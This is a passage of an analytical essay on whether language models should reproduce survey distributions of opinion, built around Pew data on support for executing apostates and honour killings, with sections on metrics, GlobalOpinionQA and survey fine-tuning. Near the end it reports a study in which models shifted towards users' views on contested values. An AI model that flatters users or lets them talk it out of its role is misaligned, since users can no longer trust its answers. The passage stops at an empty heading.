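Rounding in the published shares could move the first column by a point or two. In a simulated sample of 1,000 people, about 200 would support relatives killing the man but not the woman. A real sample of that size would contain about ten such people. A researcher who used the simulation to study attitudes to women in Pakistan would wrongly conclude that this group is large and might design a campaign to reach it.

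The same error can undercount the people a researcher most wants to count. Egyptian Muslims endorsed executing apostates (88%), stoning adulterers (80%), killing a woman for sex outside marriage (38%), attacks on civilians (29%) and killing a man for sex outside marriage (12%). If each answer were drawn independently, 0.9% of simulated Egyptians would endorse all five. The true share could be anything from zero to 12%, depending on how many of the people who endorsed the rarest killing also endorsed the others. By coincidence, independent draws would also make 0.9% endorse none of the five, and the true share could again be as high as 12%. So the simulation might understate both groups by a factor of 13.

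Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this effect on whole questionnaires. They took 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and built artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the real shares. For each real person they found the most similar artificial one. They compared those distances with the distance from each real person to the most similar other real person, using the 95th percentile of each so that the result would reflect people whom the simulation represents badly. A ratio of 1 would mean that the artificial respondents covered the population as well as another human sample. The ratio was 1.16, and 1.25 on an American election survey, although the method had access to the true shares for every question. Adding the correlations between pairs of questions brought the ratios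 down to 1.04 and 1.09. (The six language models in their main test did worse than independent draws.)

One remedy is to show the model its earlier answers before asking the next question. This lets the answers depend on one another, but the order of the questions may then matter. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) notes a known problem in statistics, that separately built conditional models may not fit any single joint distribution. For Pakistan, the model's answers might imply one population if the question about the man came first and a different one if the question about the woman did.

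Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model to learn how often people choose each answer and a second to learn which answers the same person gives. The second model writes many complete questionnaires, and the method then selects some more often than others until the totals for each question agree with the first model. It never edits an individual answer, so each questionnaire keeps its original combination of answers. In one test on a survey of teachers, this method and a model trained on separate questions matched the individual questions equally well. The test also compared them on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions move together and usually lies between 0 and 1. The separate-question model was off by 0.77 on average and the combined method by 0.003.

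The definition of distributional pluralism can accommodate all this if the researcher treats the questionnaire as the query and the full set of answers as the response. To satisfy the equation, a model must then produce the right combinations of answers as well as the right totals. But the survey has too little data to estimate how common each combination is. Two of the five Egyptian questions have two options each, and the other three have four, which makes 256 possible sets of answers before counting refusals. Pew's 1,798 respondents would average about seven per set, and some sets would have none.

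### Deciding cases

Sorensen and colleagues say their definitions extend from answers to actions, and they mention modelling what drivers on a road might do. Predicting drivers is still simulation, and a model whose output decides what happens is a harder case. An example would be a court that lets a matching model choose between execution and release for each of 100 converts with identical cases. The court could instead use majority rule and do whatever more than half the reference population favours.

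| Reference population | Executions under matching | Executions under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Muslims | 88 | 100 |
| Malaysian Muslims | 58 | 100 |
| Indonesian Muslims | 16 | 0 |
| Muslims in Kazakhstan | 1 | 0 |

The matching counts are averages and assume that the court releases the convert whenever the model draws "don't know". With the minimum shares implied by the answers of sharia's supporters alone, matching would lead to 64 executions in Egypt and 13 in Indonesia. Majority rule would still lead to 100 in Egypt and none in Indonesia.

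In every hundred cases, a matching model would spare 12 Egyptians whom majority rule would kill. In Indonesia it would kill 16 people, although most Indonesian Muslims do not favour the penalty. Minority support for killing has no effect under majority rule, but under matching each percentage point of support adds one execution per hundred cases. Across the 16 sub-Saharan African countries in Pew's surveys, majority rule would execute converts only in Djibouti, while a matching model would execute at least 19 in every hundred in each country.

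There is a case for matching when opinion is close. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe two groups of nearly equal size and show that common training methods, in their idealised form, give the slightly larger group everything, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. In the imagined court, a change in support from 49% to 51% would raise executions from none to 100 under majority rule, but only from 49 to 51 under matching. Letting a 2-point change decide every case is hard to defend if the survey's margin of error is 4 points.

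But chance alone would give two Egyptian converts with identical cases different verdicts 21% of the time, and two Indonesian converts 27% of the time. Anyone who controlled the number of draws could also sway the result. An Indonesian prosecutor who could submit a case ten times and keep the harshest verdict would obtain an execution 83% of the time, and an Egyptian defence lawyer who could do the same and keep the most lenient verdict would win a release 72% of the time.

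An operator can turn a matching model into a majority-rule model without retraining it, by setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely answer. The Egyptian model would then order 100 executions and the Indonesian model none. So a developer who claims that a model matches a population has to state the temperature as well as the population.

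### Drawing a ballot from a hat

The matching court is an old idea in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one at random and adopting its first choice. Theorists call this random dictatorship because a randomly chosen voter decides everything. If 88% of the ballots rank execution first, execution wins 88% of the time. Kim and colleagues define random dictatorship as the rule whose output exactly matches the share of people who rank each option first, which is distributional pluralism applied to a decision.

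One advantage of the rule is that it is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying on the ballot. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case an honest ballot serves the voter best. If everybody prefers one option to another, the second can't win. More support for an option never makes it less likely to win, and Kim and colleagues add that no group can, by misreporting, raise its favourite's chance of winning above the group's share of the population. When every ballot has the same chance of being drawn, the rule treats all voters equally. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), it is the only rule in its class that does.

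Gibbard's paper shows that if voters rank at least three options, any strategyproof rule that never adopts an option everyone ranks below another must be a random dictatorship, perhaps with unequal chances for different voters. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* points out that, as a consequence, no strategyproof rule always picks an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. Both results require at least three options. With only two, such as execution and release, majority vote is also strategyproof, so the theorem gives the court no reason to prefer the hat. Gibbard himself calls ballot-drawing "unattractive" and regards mixtures of this kind as "grossly defective" ways to make a community's decisions.

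The draw can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose the court can also choose prison. Say 88% of people value execution at 1, prison at 0.9 and release at 0, while the other 12% value release at 1, prison at 0.2 and execution at 0. The draw never selects prison because nobody ranks it first, so it is worth 0.88 to the first group and 0.12 to the second. Both groups would do better with prison for certain. Imprisoning someone for changing religion would still be a grave injustice, but it would spare the convert's life.

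Adding prison also makes the target hard to learn. Developers often train models on pairwise comparisons, in which people say which of two responses they prefer. Kim and colleagues prove that such data cannot always reveal how many people rank each option first. In one population, half rank execution first, prison second and release last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, half rank prison first, execution second and release last, and the other half reverse that order. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations. A matching model should execute half the converts in the first population and none in the second, but a developer with only the comparisons could not tell which population they came from.

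The rule's virtues concern how it treats voters, so they don't protect the convert on trial from what the voters choose. Pew asked the question only of Muslims, so he has no ballot. If the court gave him one, it would count no more than the ballot of someone who casually told an interviewer they favoured the penalty, because a rule that gave extra weight to strong feelings would reward voters for exaggerating them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that weighting strong and mild preferences equally can lose an unlimited amount of welfare compared with the best achievable total. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They did not generally find that pattern in their data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot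 replies and trolley problems, where losses were limited. But the case of a convert facing execution fits it closely if most of the penalty's supporters care only mildly about what happens to him.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that drawing one person to decide every case has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as drawing a new person for each case. In the Indonesian court, both methods average 16 executions per hundred converts. With a new draw each time, the number would usually be somewhere between 9 and 23. With a single draw, there would be a 16% chance that all hundred die and an 84% chance that none do. Many people would think this difference important, even though the average is the same.

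Majority rule also ignores how much the convert has to lose. Adding up everyone's welfare would count his loss, but could still favor executing him if enough people each gained a little from his death. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore consider floors below which no individual's welfare may fall. They suggest, for example, that nobody should be worse off than under a model that chooses at random. If the court decided only apostasy cases and had only two verdicts, that floor would still allow it to execute half the converts. The floor would also apply to converts only if the court had counted them among the people whose welfare matters.

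## Measuring how real models answer

A researcher can test how closely an existing model matches a population by asking it the survey question many times and comparing the share of each answer with the survey's results. A few routine choices, such as how to count refusals, can make the same model look well matched or badly matched.

### Asking the question and counting the answers

The procedure has five steps:

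1. Give the model the question as respondents heard it, with the same answer options. Start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, and set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.
2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each option, or draw repeated samples and count them.
3. Record refusals separately.
4. Repeat the test with the options in a different order, and again with the question reworded.
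5. Compare the resulting shares with the target distribution, including its share of people who gave no answer.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the model's probabilities for the second step. They wrote the start of the model's reply, an unfinished sentence about which option it would pick if it had to pick one, ending in an opening bracket. The natural next character was the letter of an option, and they recorded the probability of each letter.

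This method has no sampling error, but it doesn't let the model decline. A model that would refuse the apostasy question in 99 conversations out of 100 still has to divide its probability between "favour" and "oppose", so the result describes a reply that users would almost never see. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, their model was asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it put 67.3% of its probability on "Depends on the situation". When they let it write freely, it chose that option and then added that, as an AI system, it does not make moral judgements. Scoring only the letter would count this as an opinion and miss the disclaimer, which retracts most of it.

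Sampling shows what users would see, and it also works with models whose developers don't release probabilities, but it requires many samples. If a model's true rate of endorsement is 88%, a researcher needs about 1,000 samples to bring the margin of error down to 2 points. To conclude at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 samples with no endorsements.

Refusals can badly distort the result. Suppose a researcher puts the apostasy question to a model 100 times, and the model refuses 90 times, opposes the penalty nine times and favours it once. If the researcher drops the refusals, the reported support is 10%, ten times the 1% that users would see. Counting the refusals as "no answer" keeps the 1%, but treats a refusal that comes from safety training as equivalent to a Malaysian's indecision. A model could then match the 19% of Malaysian Muslims who gave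 no answer without reproducing anything about their opinions. The safest course is to publish the refusal rate next to the other shares and let readers combine them. Replies that only report a poll result also need their own category.

Option order can produce a false match between a model's answers and a survey's. If a model always picks the first option, and the researcher shuffles the order and averages the results, "favour" gets 50%. That looks like a divided population, and it is only 8 points from the share of Malaysian Muslims who favoured the penalty. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order separately before averaging them. Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options and found that their main conclusions hardly changed. That is reassuring about averages over thousands of questions, but it doesn't guarantee much about any single question.

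Rewording the question is useful for a similar reason. If a model's support for a killing falls from 80% to 10% when "favour" becomes "support", neither number is good evidence of how it would answer people. But the target comes from answers to the original wording, and people's answers also change with the wording, as the two surveys on honour killing suggest. So the comparison with the target should use the original question, and the reworded versions should be used only to check whether the model's answers are stable.

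### Four distances and what they miss

The usual measures are easier to understand on a target with two answers and no refusals. About 64% of Egyptian Muslims favoured both sharia as official law and the death penalty for apostasy, and the other 36% did not. Suppose a model is asked about the two together and answers no every time.

Let P be the target distribution and Q the model's distribution. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

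TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

For the model that always says no, it is ½ × (0.64 + 0.64), or 0.64, which means that 64% of the model's answers would have to change to match the survey.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, from target to model, adds up logarithms of ratios instead:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

Here the first term is 0.64 × log(0.64 / 0), so the divergence is infinite. This happens whenever the model never gives an answer that at least one respondent gave.

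Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the infinity by comparing both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

It ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, and this model scores 0.66. The same model scores 0.55 with natural logarithms, so readers need to know the base to interpret a published figure.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale. With two options one step apart, it equals total variation. The table gives all four measures for models that answer yes at different rates to a question with a 64/36 target.

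| How often the model says yes | Total variation and Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon distance (base 2) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 | 0.66 | infinite |
| 1% of the time | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| Half the time | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Always | 0.36 | 0.46 | infinite |

By total variation, a model that always endorses execution matches the survey much better than one that never does. A low distance therefore shows only that a model is close to the survey, not that it is safe. Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for both models, so it can't distinguish them, but it falls to 3.3 bits if a model endorses execution once in 100 attempts instead of never, a change that few users would notice.

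Researchers often avoid the infinity by adding a tiny probability to answers the model never gives, but the result then depends on how much they add. For the model that always says no, adding one in a thousand gives 5.4 bits, and adding one in a million gives 11.8. Measuring from model to target instead gives a finite 1.5 bits. I would not use this measure alone on killing items.

Wasserstein distance is most useful when the answers form a scale. Among Egyptian Muslims, 18% said that attacks on civilians were "sometimes" justified. Suppose one model moves all of that 18% to "often" and another moves it to "never", and both match every other share. Total variation is 0.18 for both. The Wasserstein distance is 0.18 steps for the first and 0.36 for the second, because "never" is two steps away from "sometimes". Again the model that shows more support for killing gets the better score. The measure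 also assumes that every step is the same size, though the step from "never" to "rarely" may matter most to people at risk of attack. And "don't know" has no natural place on the scale, which gives researchers who use Wasserstein distance a reason to drop those responses.

These problems get worse when a researcher reports only an average. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions, ten of which are killing items with a 64/36 target. One model matches all ten and another never endorses a killing, and they give identical answers to the other 990. Their mean total variation distances differ by:

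10 × 0.64 / 1,000 = 0.0064

In a table with two decimal places, that difference would appear as 0.01 or not at all. Yet the first model would endorse execution in most conversations about those ten questions, while the second never would. Evaluators could easily show this by listing the killing items separately, with the model's rate of endorsement on each one.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Most research on whose opinions models express has reported averages of this kind. The best-known cross-national benchmark is GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question they calculated 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and each country's, then averaged over questions. In a benchmark of that size, never endorsing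 killing on ten items about it would lower a model's average by less than 0.003.

The one chat model tested was trained at Anthropic, partly with a written list of principles. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also far more concentrated on one option than any population's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the United States, 41% of people chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

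The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. On average this moved its answers closer to that country's, but its answers to individual questions could still be far off. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model put 0.8% on that answer by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian would, so it went from about 30 points too low to about 43 points too high. With the Russian prompt, it put only 0.5% on "morally acceptable", the answer 42.1% of Russians gave. Its written reply cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

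Asking in another language changed the answers less, and questions in Russian still produced answers closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. The persona and the language produced opposite answers when Durmus and colleagues asked whether people should be free to make public statements that call for violent protests. Asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model wrote that the government should be able to prevent such statements, which 57% of people in Turkey also chose, but when asked in Turkish, it defended the right to make them.

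That question concerns speech about violence. Whether the benchmark also has questions about killing itself depends on how broadly one defines them. Both of its sources have included some. Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes survey asked people in six mainly Muslim countries in 2005 about suicide bombing and other violence against civilians, and the World Values Survey asks whether terrorism is justifiable. The 88% figure for Egypt comes from a survey that is not one of these two sources. Durmus and colleagues report no separate result for any killing item, but anyone could look for such items in their published data file and run them.

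At least one row in that file, *llm global opinions*, does concern violence that is likely to kill: whether military force can be justified against countries that "may seriously threaten our country, but have not attacked us". The shares answering "often" or "sometimes" were 74% in Pakistan, 69% in the United States, 68% in Israel, 66% in Britain and 6% in Jordan. The people killed would have attacked nobody, at least so far, and a model matching Americans' answers would endorse killing them about two times in three. Many readers will find that less shocking than the Egyptian result, and they could point out that the question mentions a serious threat and that states have a recognised right to defend themselves. Still, this question is much better than the apostasy one for comparing countries, because Pew put it to people of many religions.

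The file needs checking before anyone uses it as a target. The American shares for the military question are 22, 44, 17 and 13 divided by 96, so somebody apparently dropped the 4% who gave no answer and rescaled the rest. The missing share for Pakistan seems to be 6%, and the 74% would be 70% without the rescaling. Another row covers the question of whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but it lists answers from several unrelated questions, including two about the coronavirus. Its entry for the United States puts 54% on the view that many national problems can be solved by working with other countries. A model that answered the terrorism question sensibly would score poorly on this row.

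The country labels can also mislead. According to the *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, which Durmus and colleagues published with the data, each row has a question, its options, the source survey and the shares by country, but no column for the year or for who within the country was asked. Pew Research Center put its 2005 question on suicide bombing only to Muslims, in a group of countries that included Lebanon, where a large part of the population is Christian. If a row with that question appeared under "Lebanon", a researcher would take it for the opinion of all Lebanese. Durmus and colleagues also warn that surveys designed for people may not validly measure language models.

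### What alignment training does to the match

A newly trained language model only continues text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether this second stage moves models away from human distributions. They compared models before and after it on 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had answers from both the United States and Japan. Models without the second stage don't reliably reply with a letter, so each prompt began with a few worked examples whose answers were random. The results are averages over five such prompts. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance from each country's answers, where a lower number is a closer match.

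| Model | United States, before | United States, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (after: Tulu) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

All the distances grew after training, though barely for GPT-3, and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that its two versions were the same model before and after training. On a separate set of personality questions, GPT-3 was the only model whose later version was the closer match. The distance between Americans and Japanese on the same scale was 0.26, and every model in the table, before or after training, was further than that from both countries.

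The change came mostly from the later models being more certain. The earlier models had about twice the entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that this is because the first stage of training rewards a model for producing each continuation about as often as it occurs in the text, so the model may learn something like the spread of opinion among people who write on the internet. The second stage doesn't reward matching those frequencies. Durmus and colleagues had found that the amount of this later training made little difference to whose opinions their model resembled, but all the models they compared had received some of it, so the two findings don't conflict.

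None of this shows what happened to the questions about killing. The rule that both countries must have answered a question would exclude any that Pew asked only in mainly Muslim countries, such as its 2005 question on suicide bombing. The terrorism question charted by Our World in Data could have stayed in, since it is asked of national populations. Even then, one question out of 741 couldn't change the averages much.

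A worse match also wouldn't obviously be bad here. On a question about jobs or trade, losing the spread of opinion is a defect for anyone who wants to simulate a population. On the apostasy question, a developer may have deliberately trained the model never to say "favour". The average distance rises in both cases, so someone who cites the finding as proof that alignment training harms pluralism would need to look at different questions from someone who cites it as proof that the training works.

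### Training a model to match a survey

More recent work tries to close the gap through training. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on country-level survey results by adjusting the probability of the first word of each answer. The trained models beat prompting even on questions, countries and a whole survey left out of the training, although the best of them still struggled with unfamiliar questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, built SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 questions with the answers of many subgroups. Fine-tuning on it reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46% compared with other methods.

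A smaller experiment shows the side effects most clearly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama model of about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on survey questions that Pew had asked Americans. Of the 1,506 questions, 70% were used for training and 15% were kept for a final test. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.22 for the original model on all the questions and 0.13 for the trained model on the test questions. The improvement of 0.09 is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of questions. But the trained model scored almost the same on questions it had seen (0.12), so it had learned more than a list of answers.

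Jo compared this with the simpler method of changing the temperature. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the right answers in advance. As Jo notes, temperature can't change which option is the most likely. If a model prefers "oppose" on a killing item, raising its temperature can bring "favour" close to 50% but never above it, which leaves it at least 38 points short of the Egyptian share. A developer who wants to match Egyptian Muslims therefore has to change the model itself.

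The training method makes such a change likely if killing items are in the data. Jo used cross-entropy loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ P(y) × log Q(y)

Cross-entropy loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to model plus a constant, so it is equally sensitive to answers the model never gives. With a 64/36 target, the lowest possible loss is 0.65 (in natural logarithms). A model that says yes once in a thousand times has a loss of about 4.4, nearly seven times the minimum. Ten items about killing that hardly affect the average score can therefore still produce some of the largest penalties during training, which would push the model towards endorsing killing on those items. A developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

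Leaving those items out might not be enough. In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, politics or the environment, and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination brought the model closer to public opinion on the topic it had not seen. This helps anyone who wants to predict new polls, but it also raises the possibility that a model trained on Egyptian answers about prayer, dress and divorce would move towards Egyptian answers about executing apostates. Jo's topics were nothing like that and the respondents were Americans, so this is a guess that somebody should test.

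Outside the surveys, the survey-trained model did worse on a standard test of general knowledge in almost every subject Jo displayed, and it was less certain of its answers. Jo suspects that training on the letters of survey options interfered with its use of letters for exam options. Jo also asked both versions eight open questions, 100 times each, including "What are your thoughts on the death penalty?", and saw no difference between their replies.

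A second model, which Jo trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, changed in other ways. It did better on the knowledge test, but it ended about a third of its short stories early and consistently told the set-up of a joke without the punchline. These changes would have been hard to predict from the training data, and Jo concludes that such training has unstable effects on other tasks.

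The death penalty result matters most for this test because it suggests that a model's survey answers can move a long way towards a population's while its writing in conversation stays the same. If that holds for larger models and for killing items, a developer could pass a test of distributional pluralism with a chatbot that never endorses a killing in prose. A critic who found that a model put 88% probability on the letter for "favour" would also have shown little about what users read. But one small model and one general question about capital punishment are weak evidence for either conclusion.

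### The study that is missing

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured how current models answer Pew's questions on apostasy, stoning, honour killing or attacks on civilians, by country and by language. The closest studies used models from 2023 and 2024 or very small ones, and averaged over questions mostly about politics. So nobody yet knows whether a leading model asked to answer as an Egyptian Muslim would favour the penalty 88% of the time, every time or never.

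A simple study could put the five items on killing that Pew asked in Egypt, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan to a model in two ways: by asking how a Muslim adult in each country would have answered in 2011, and by asking the model to answer as one. The prompts have to specify "Muslim" and the year because the target distribution is for Muslims in that year. Each version would run in English and in a language that Pew's interviewers used in that country, with two wordings and two option orders. At 100 samples each, that makes 32,000 replies. Another 10,000 would cover the same questions with no persona, in English and the four other languages, to measure the model's answers when it isn't asked to represent anyone. Each combination of item, country, language and type of prompt would have 400 replies, enough for a margin of error of 5 points or less.

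The measurement should use Pew's own translations where available. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions, and native speakers rated a sample of the translations highly. But a small change in the meaning of a word such as "favour" could affect answers to these questions more than answers to most others.

The choice of countries matters because support for executing apostates varied widely among them. A model that gave every Muslim persona the Egyptian answer would match Egypt perfectly but overstate support by 72 points in Indonesia and 87 in Kazakhstan. A test on Egypt alone would miss this stereotyping and might even reward it. Given the Russian result in GlobalOpinionQA, stereotyping is the error I would expect first.

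A comparison question would help explain any failure. Pew asked the same people whether they favoured sharia as official law, and support was far lower in Kazakhstan than in the other three countries. If a model matched those shares but never favoured execution, safety training would be the likely explanation. If it matched neither set of results, it probably represents the countries poorly. Refusals would also need to be compared across the two questions, since a model that declines every question about religion is behaving differently from one that declines only the questions about killing.

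The researchers would also have to check whether a model had memorised the numbers, because Pew's tables and the mistaken 64% for Egypt have both been public since 2013. A model that predicted 64% might only be repeating an old newspaper article. Testing it on an unpublished survey would avoid this problem.

Finally, the study should include requests for advice, even though no survey supplies a target for them. It could follow Pourdavood (2026), *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, which put 55 World Values Survey items to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice. For apostasy, the request could be the message from the Egyptian whose brother has found out that he no longer believes. The researchers would then record whether the reply treats execution as deserved, whether it helps him stay safe, and whether either changes when he writes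 in Arabic.

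## Deciding what to do with the endorsing answers

Even if a study like that showed that a model matches Egyptian Muslims exactly, the model's developer would still have to decide whether to release it. The developer could keep every answer in the target distribution, keep them all but use the model only for research, remove the answers that endorse killing, or deny that a poll can settle what a model should value. Each position has a serious argument for it, and some are compatible.

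### Keeping every answer

Someone who keeps the full distribution can argue that removing answers misrepresents real people, sometimes in ways that harm those most at risk. Suppose a Jordanian ministry uses simulated respondents to plan a campaign against honour killings of women, which 41% of Jordanian Muslims endorsed in Pew's survey. If the developer had removed the endorsing answers, none of the simulated respondents would support the killings, and the ministry might spend its money elsewhere.

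Bao and colleagues similarly complain that developers often discard training examples on which people disagree, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. They also cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile was a hybrid that matched no real population. A simulated Egypt in which no Muslim favours executing apostates would be unrealistic in the same way.

Developers who start removing answers may also find it hard to stop. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, list popular views that conflict with the public commitments of the major AI companies. They cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. They also calculate that countries where majorities reject homosexuality contain well over two billion adults. They use these figures to argue against matching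 populations at all, but a defender of the full distribution could use them to argue that a model without these views would misrepresent humanity.

These arguments support keeping complete data, but the data can be complete without a public assistant voicing it. The Jordanian ministry could read Pew's tables. A survey records opinions that people already hold, whereas an assistant that favours execution in 88% of conversations adds new, fluent statements of support for the majority's view. Kazeev and Phan warn that a model aligned to local preferences can turn the common sense of a bad system into advice, templates and scripts on a large scale. If enough Egyptians consulted such an assistant, the next survey would partly measure its influence.

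Defenders of full fidelity can correctly reply that an assistant that always opposed the penalty would influence people too, and that no available model is neutral. But treating the two kinds of influence as equally bad requires believing that an opinion gains some authority from being common, which is the claim in dispute. The argument for full fidelity is therefore strong for datasets and simulations, but much weaker for systems that talk to the public.

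### Matching only in research

Restricting matching to research keeps the strong part of that argument. It is also close to what Sorensen and colleagues recommend, since most of the uses they list for distributional pluralism are in research. On this view, a survey simulator should favour the penalty 88% of the time, but a chatbot should not.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a principle for drawing that line: developers should align each system with standards appropriate to its social role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They accept preference matching for systems with a narrow scope but think a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant respects other people as well as the values of the person it helps, so it might refuse a user's request to harm others directly.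 A simulator's role is to represent a population accurately, so a simulator and an assistant can answer the same question differently without contradiction.

The poll can still inform advice when matching is restricted. Ratto and colleagues suggest that a system need not give harmful or oppressive perspectives an equal voice and can instead treat them as risks. The 88% figure is a reason for the Egyptian whose brother has discovered his loss of faith to be careful about whom he tells next. An assistant can use it to warn him without agreeing with the respondents.

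It is harder to say whether a single general assistant can keep the two roles apart. Consider the request "Answer as a devout Egyptian would: my cousin has left Islam, so what should happen to him?" A novelist, a survey researcher or an angry relative could send it, and the wording doesn't reveal who did. If the assistant treated 1 in 1,000 requests for advice as requests for a simulation, 100,000 messages from worried converts asking for advice would produce about 88 replies in favour of execution.

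There is some evidence that a model can keep its own values separate from those a prompt asks it to express. Kazeev and Phan cite research suggesting that the two operate through distinct mechanisms. The small model that learned to match survey answers still wrote about the death penalty as before, which is consistent with this. But a model with separate mechanisms can still use the wrong one when a user insists. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, on questions about contested values. Both models often shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they had principled grounds for doing so. The test was small and did not involve simulated respondents, but it suggests that a user might talk an assistant out of its role.

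Separate systems for research and public use would be safer. Jo describes an existing design in which several "community" models each simulate part of a population, and another model combines their outputs. A company could reserve models like these for researchers and keep them out of its public assistant. Jo points out, though, that the design assumes each community model represents its group well, which is hard to test. For a single system that plays both roles, Ratto and colleagues argue that choosing a role is a matter of governance and that the system shouldn't simply infer it from the user's text. They want the system to record why it activated a role and what it assumed.

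Simulations can also affect decisions. A government could ask a simulator whether the public would accept an apostasy law and treat the answer as a mandate. But it could do the same with an ordinary poll, so this risk is a reason for caution about how governments use opinion data in general. The more serious problem with restricting matching to research is that developers still need a basis other than the survey distribution for the public assistant's answers.

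### Removing unpopular answers

Sorensen and colleagues suggest a window of reasonable answers as a remedy for harmful opinions. To build it, a developer would survey a population and group similar answers. The developer would then narrow the list, which could be done by polling people on which answers are reasonable, setting a minimum level of support or applying some top-down filter.

A minimum level of support is the easiest of these to apply because nobody has to judge the answers morally. The table shows its effect on four of Pew's results from 2011–2012, assuming the developer removes every answer below the threshold and rescales the rest to 100%.

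| Muslims in | Killing | Threshold | Opinion removed | Endorsement before | Endorsement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Executing apostates | 20% | "Favour" (16%) | 16% | 0% |
| Egypt | Executing apostates | 20% | "Oppose" (10%) | 88% | 100% |
| Malaysia | Executing apostates | 25% | "Oppose" (23%) | 58% | 100% |
| Afghanistan | Relatives killing a woman who dishonours the family | 25% | "Never justified" (24%) | 60% | 100% |

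In Indonesia, the threshold works as its designer intended. In Egypt, the same threshold keeps support for execution and removes opposition to it. The Afghan case is the worst because the 24% who said that such a killing is never justified fall just short of the threshold, and the 16% who said "rarely" or gave no answer also miss it. "Often" and "sometimes" add up to 60%, so at least one of them has about 30% or more and survives. A filter meant to remove harmful answers would therefore leave a model that endorsed the killing every time.

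No other threshold would solve this, because a threshold removes the least popular answers first and so can never delete a majority's answer while keeping a minority's. A threshold works when the harmful view is rare, which may be the case Sorensen and colleagues had in mind, but it makes things worse when the harmful view is common.

Polling people on which answers are reasonable is more promising, since a person can find an answer reasonable without agreeing with it. But someone who believes that God prescribed the penalty for apostasy is unlikely to call it unreasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer has the same weakness, since wide agreement is enough to qualify. They also count an answer as correct, and not just reasonable, if an overwhelming majority agree with it "across various backgrounds". Requiring various backgrounds presumably stops one country's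 majority from making its opinion count as correct, but their definition of a reasonable answer doesn't include that requirement.

That leaves their top-down restrictions, such as safety, to do all the work on questions about killing.

### Setting a rights floor

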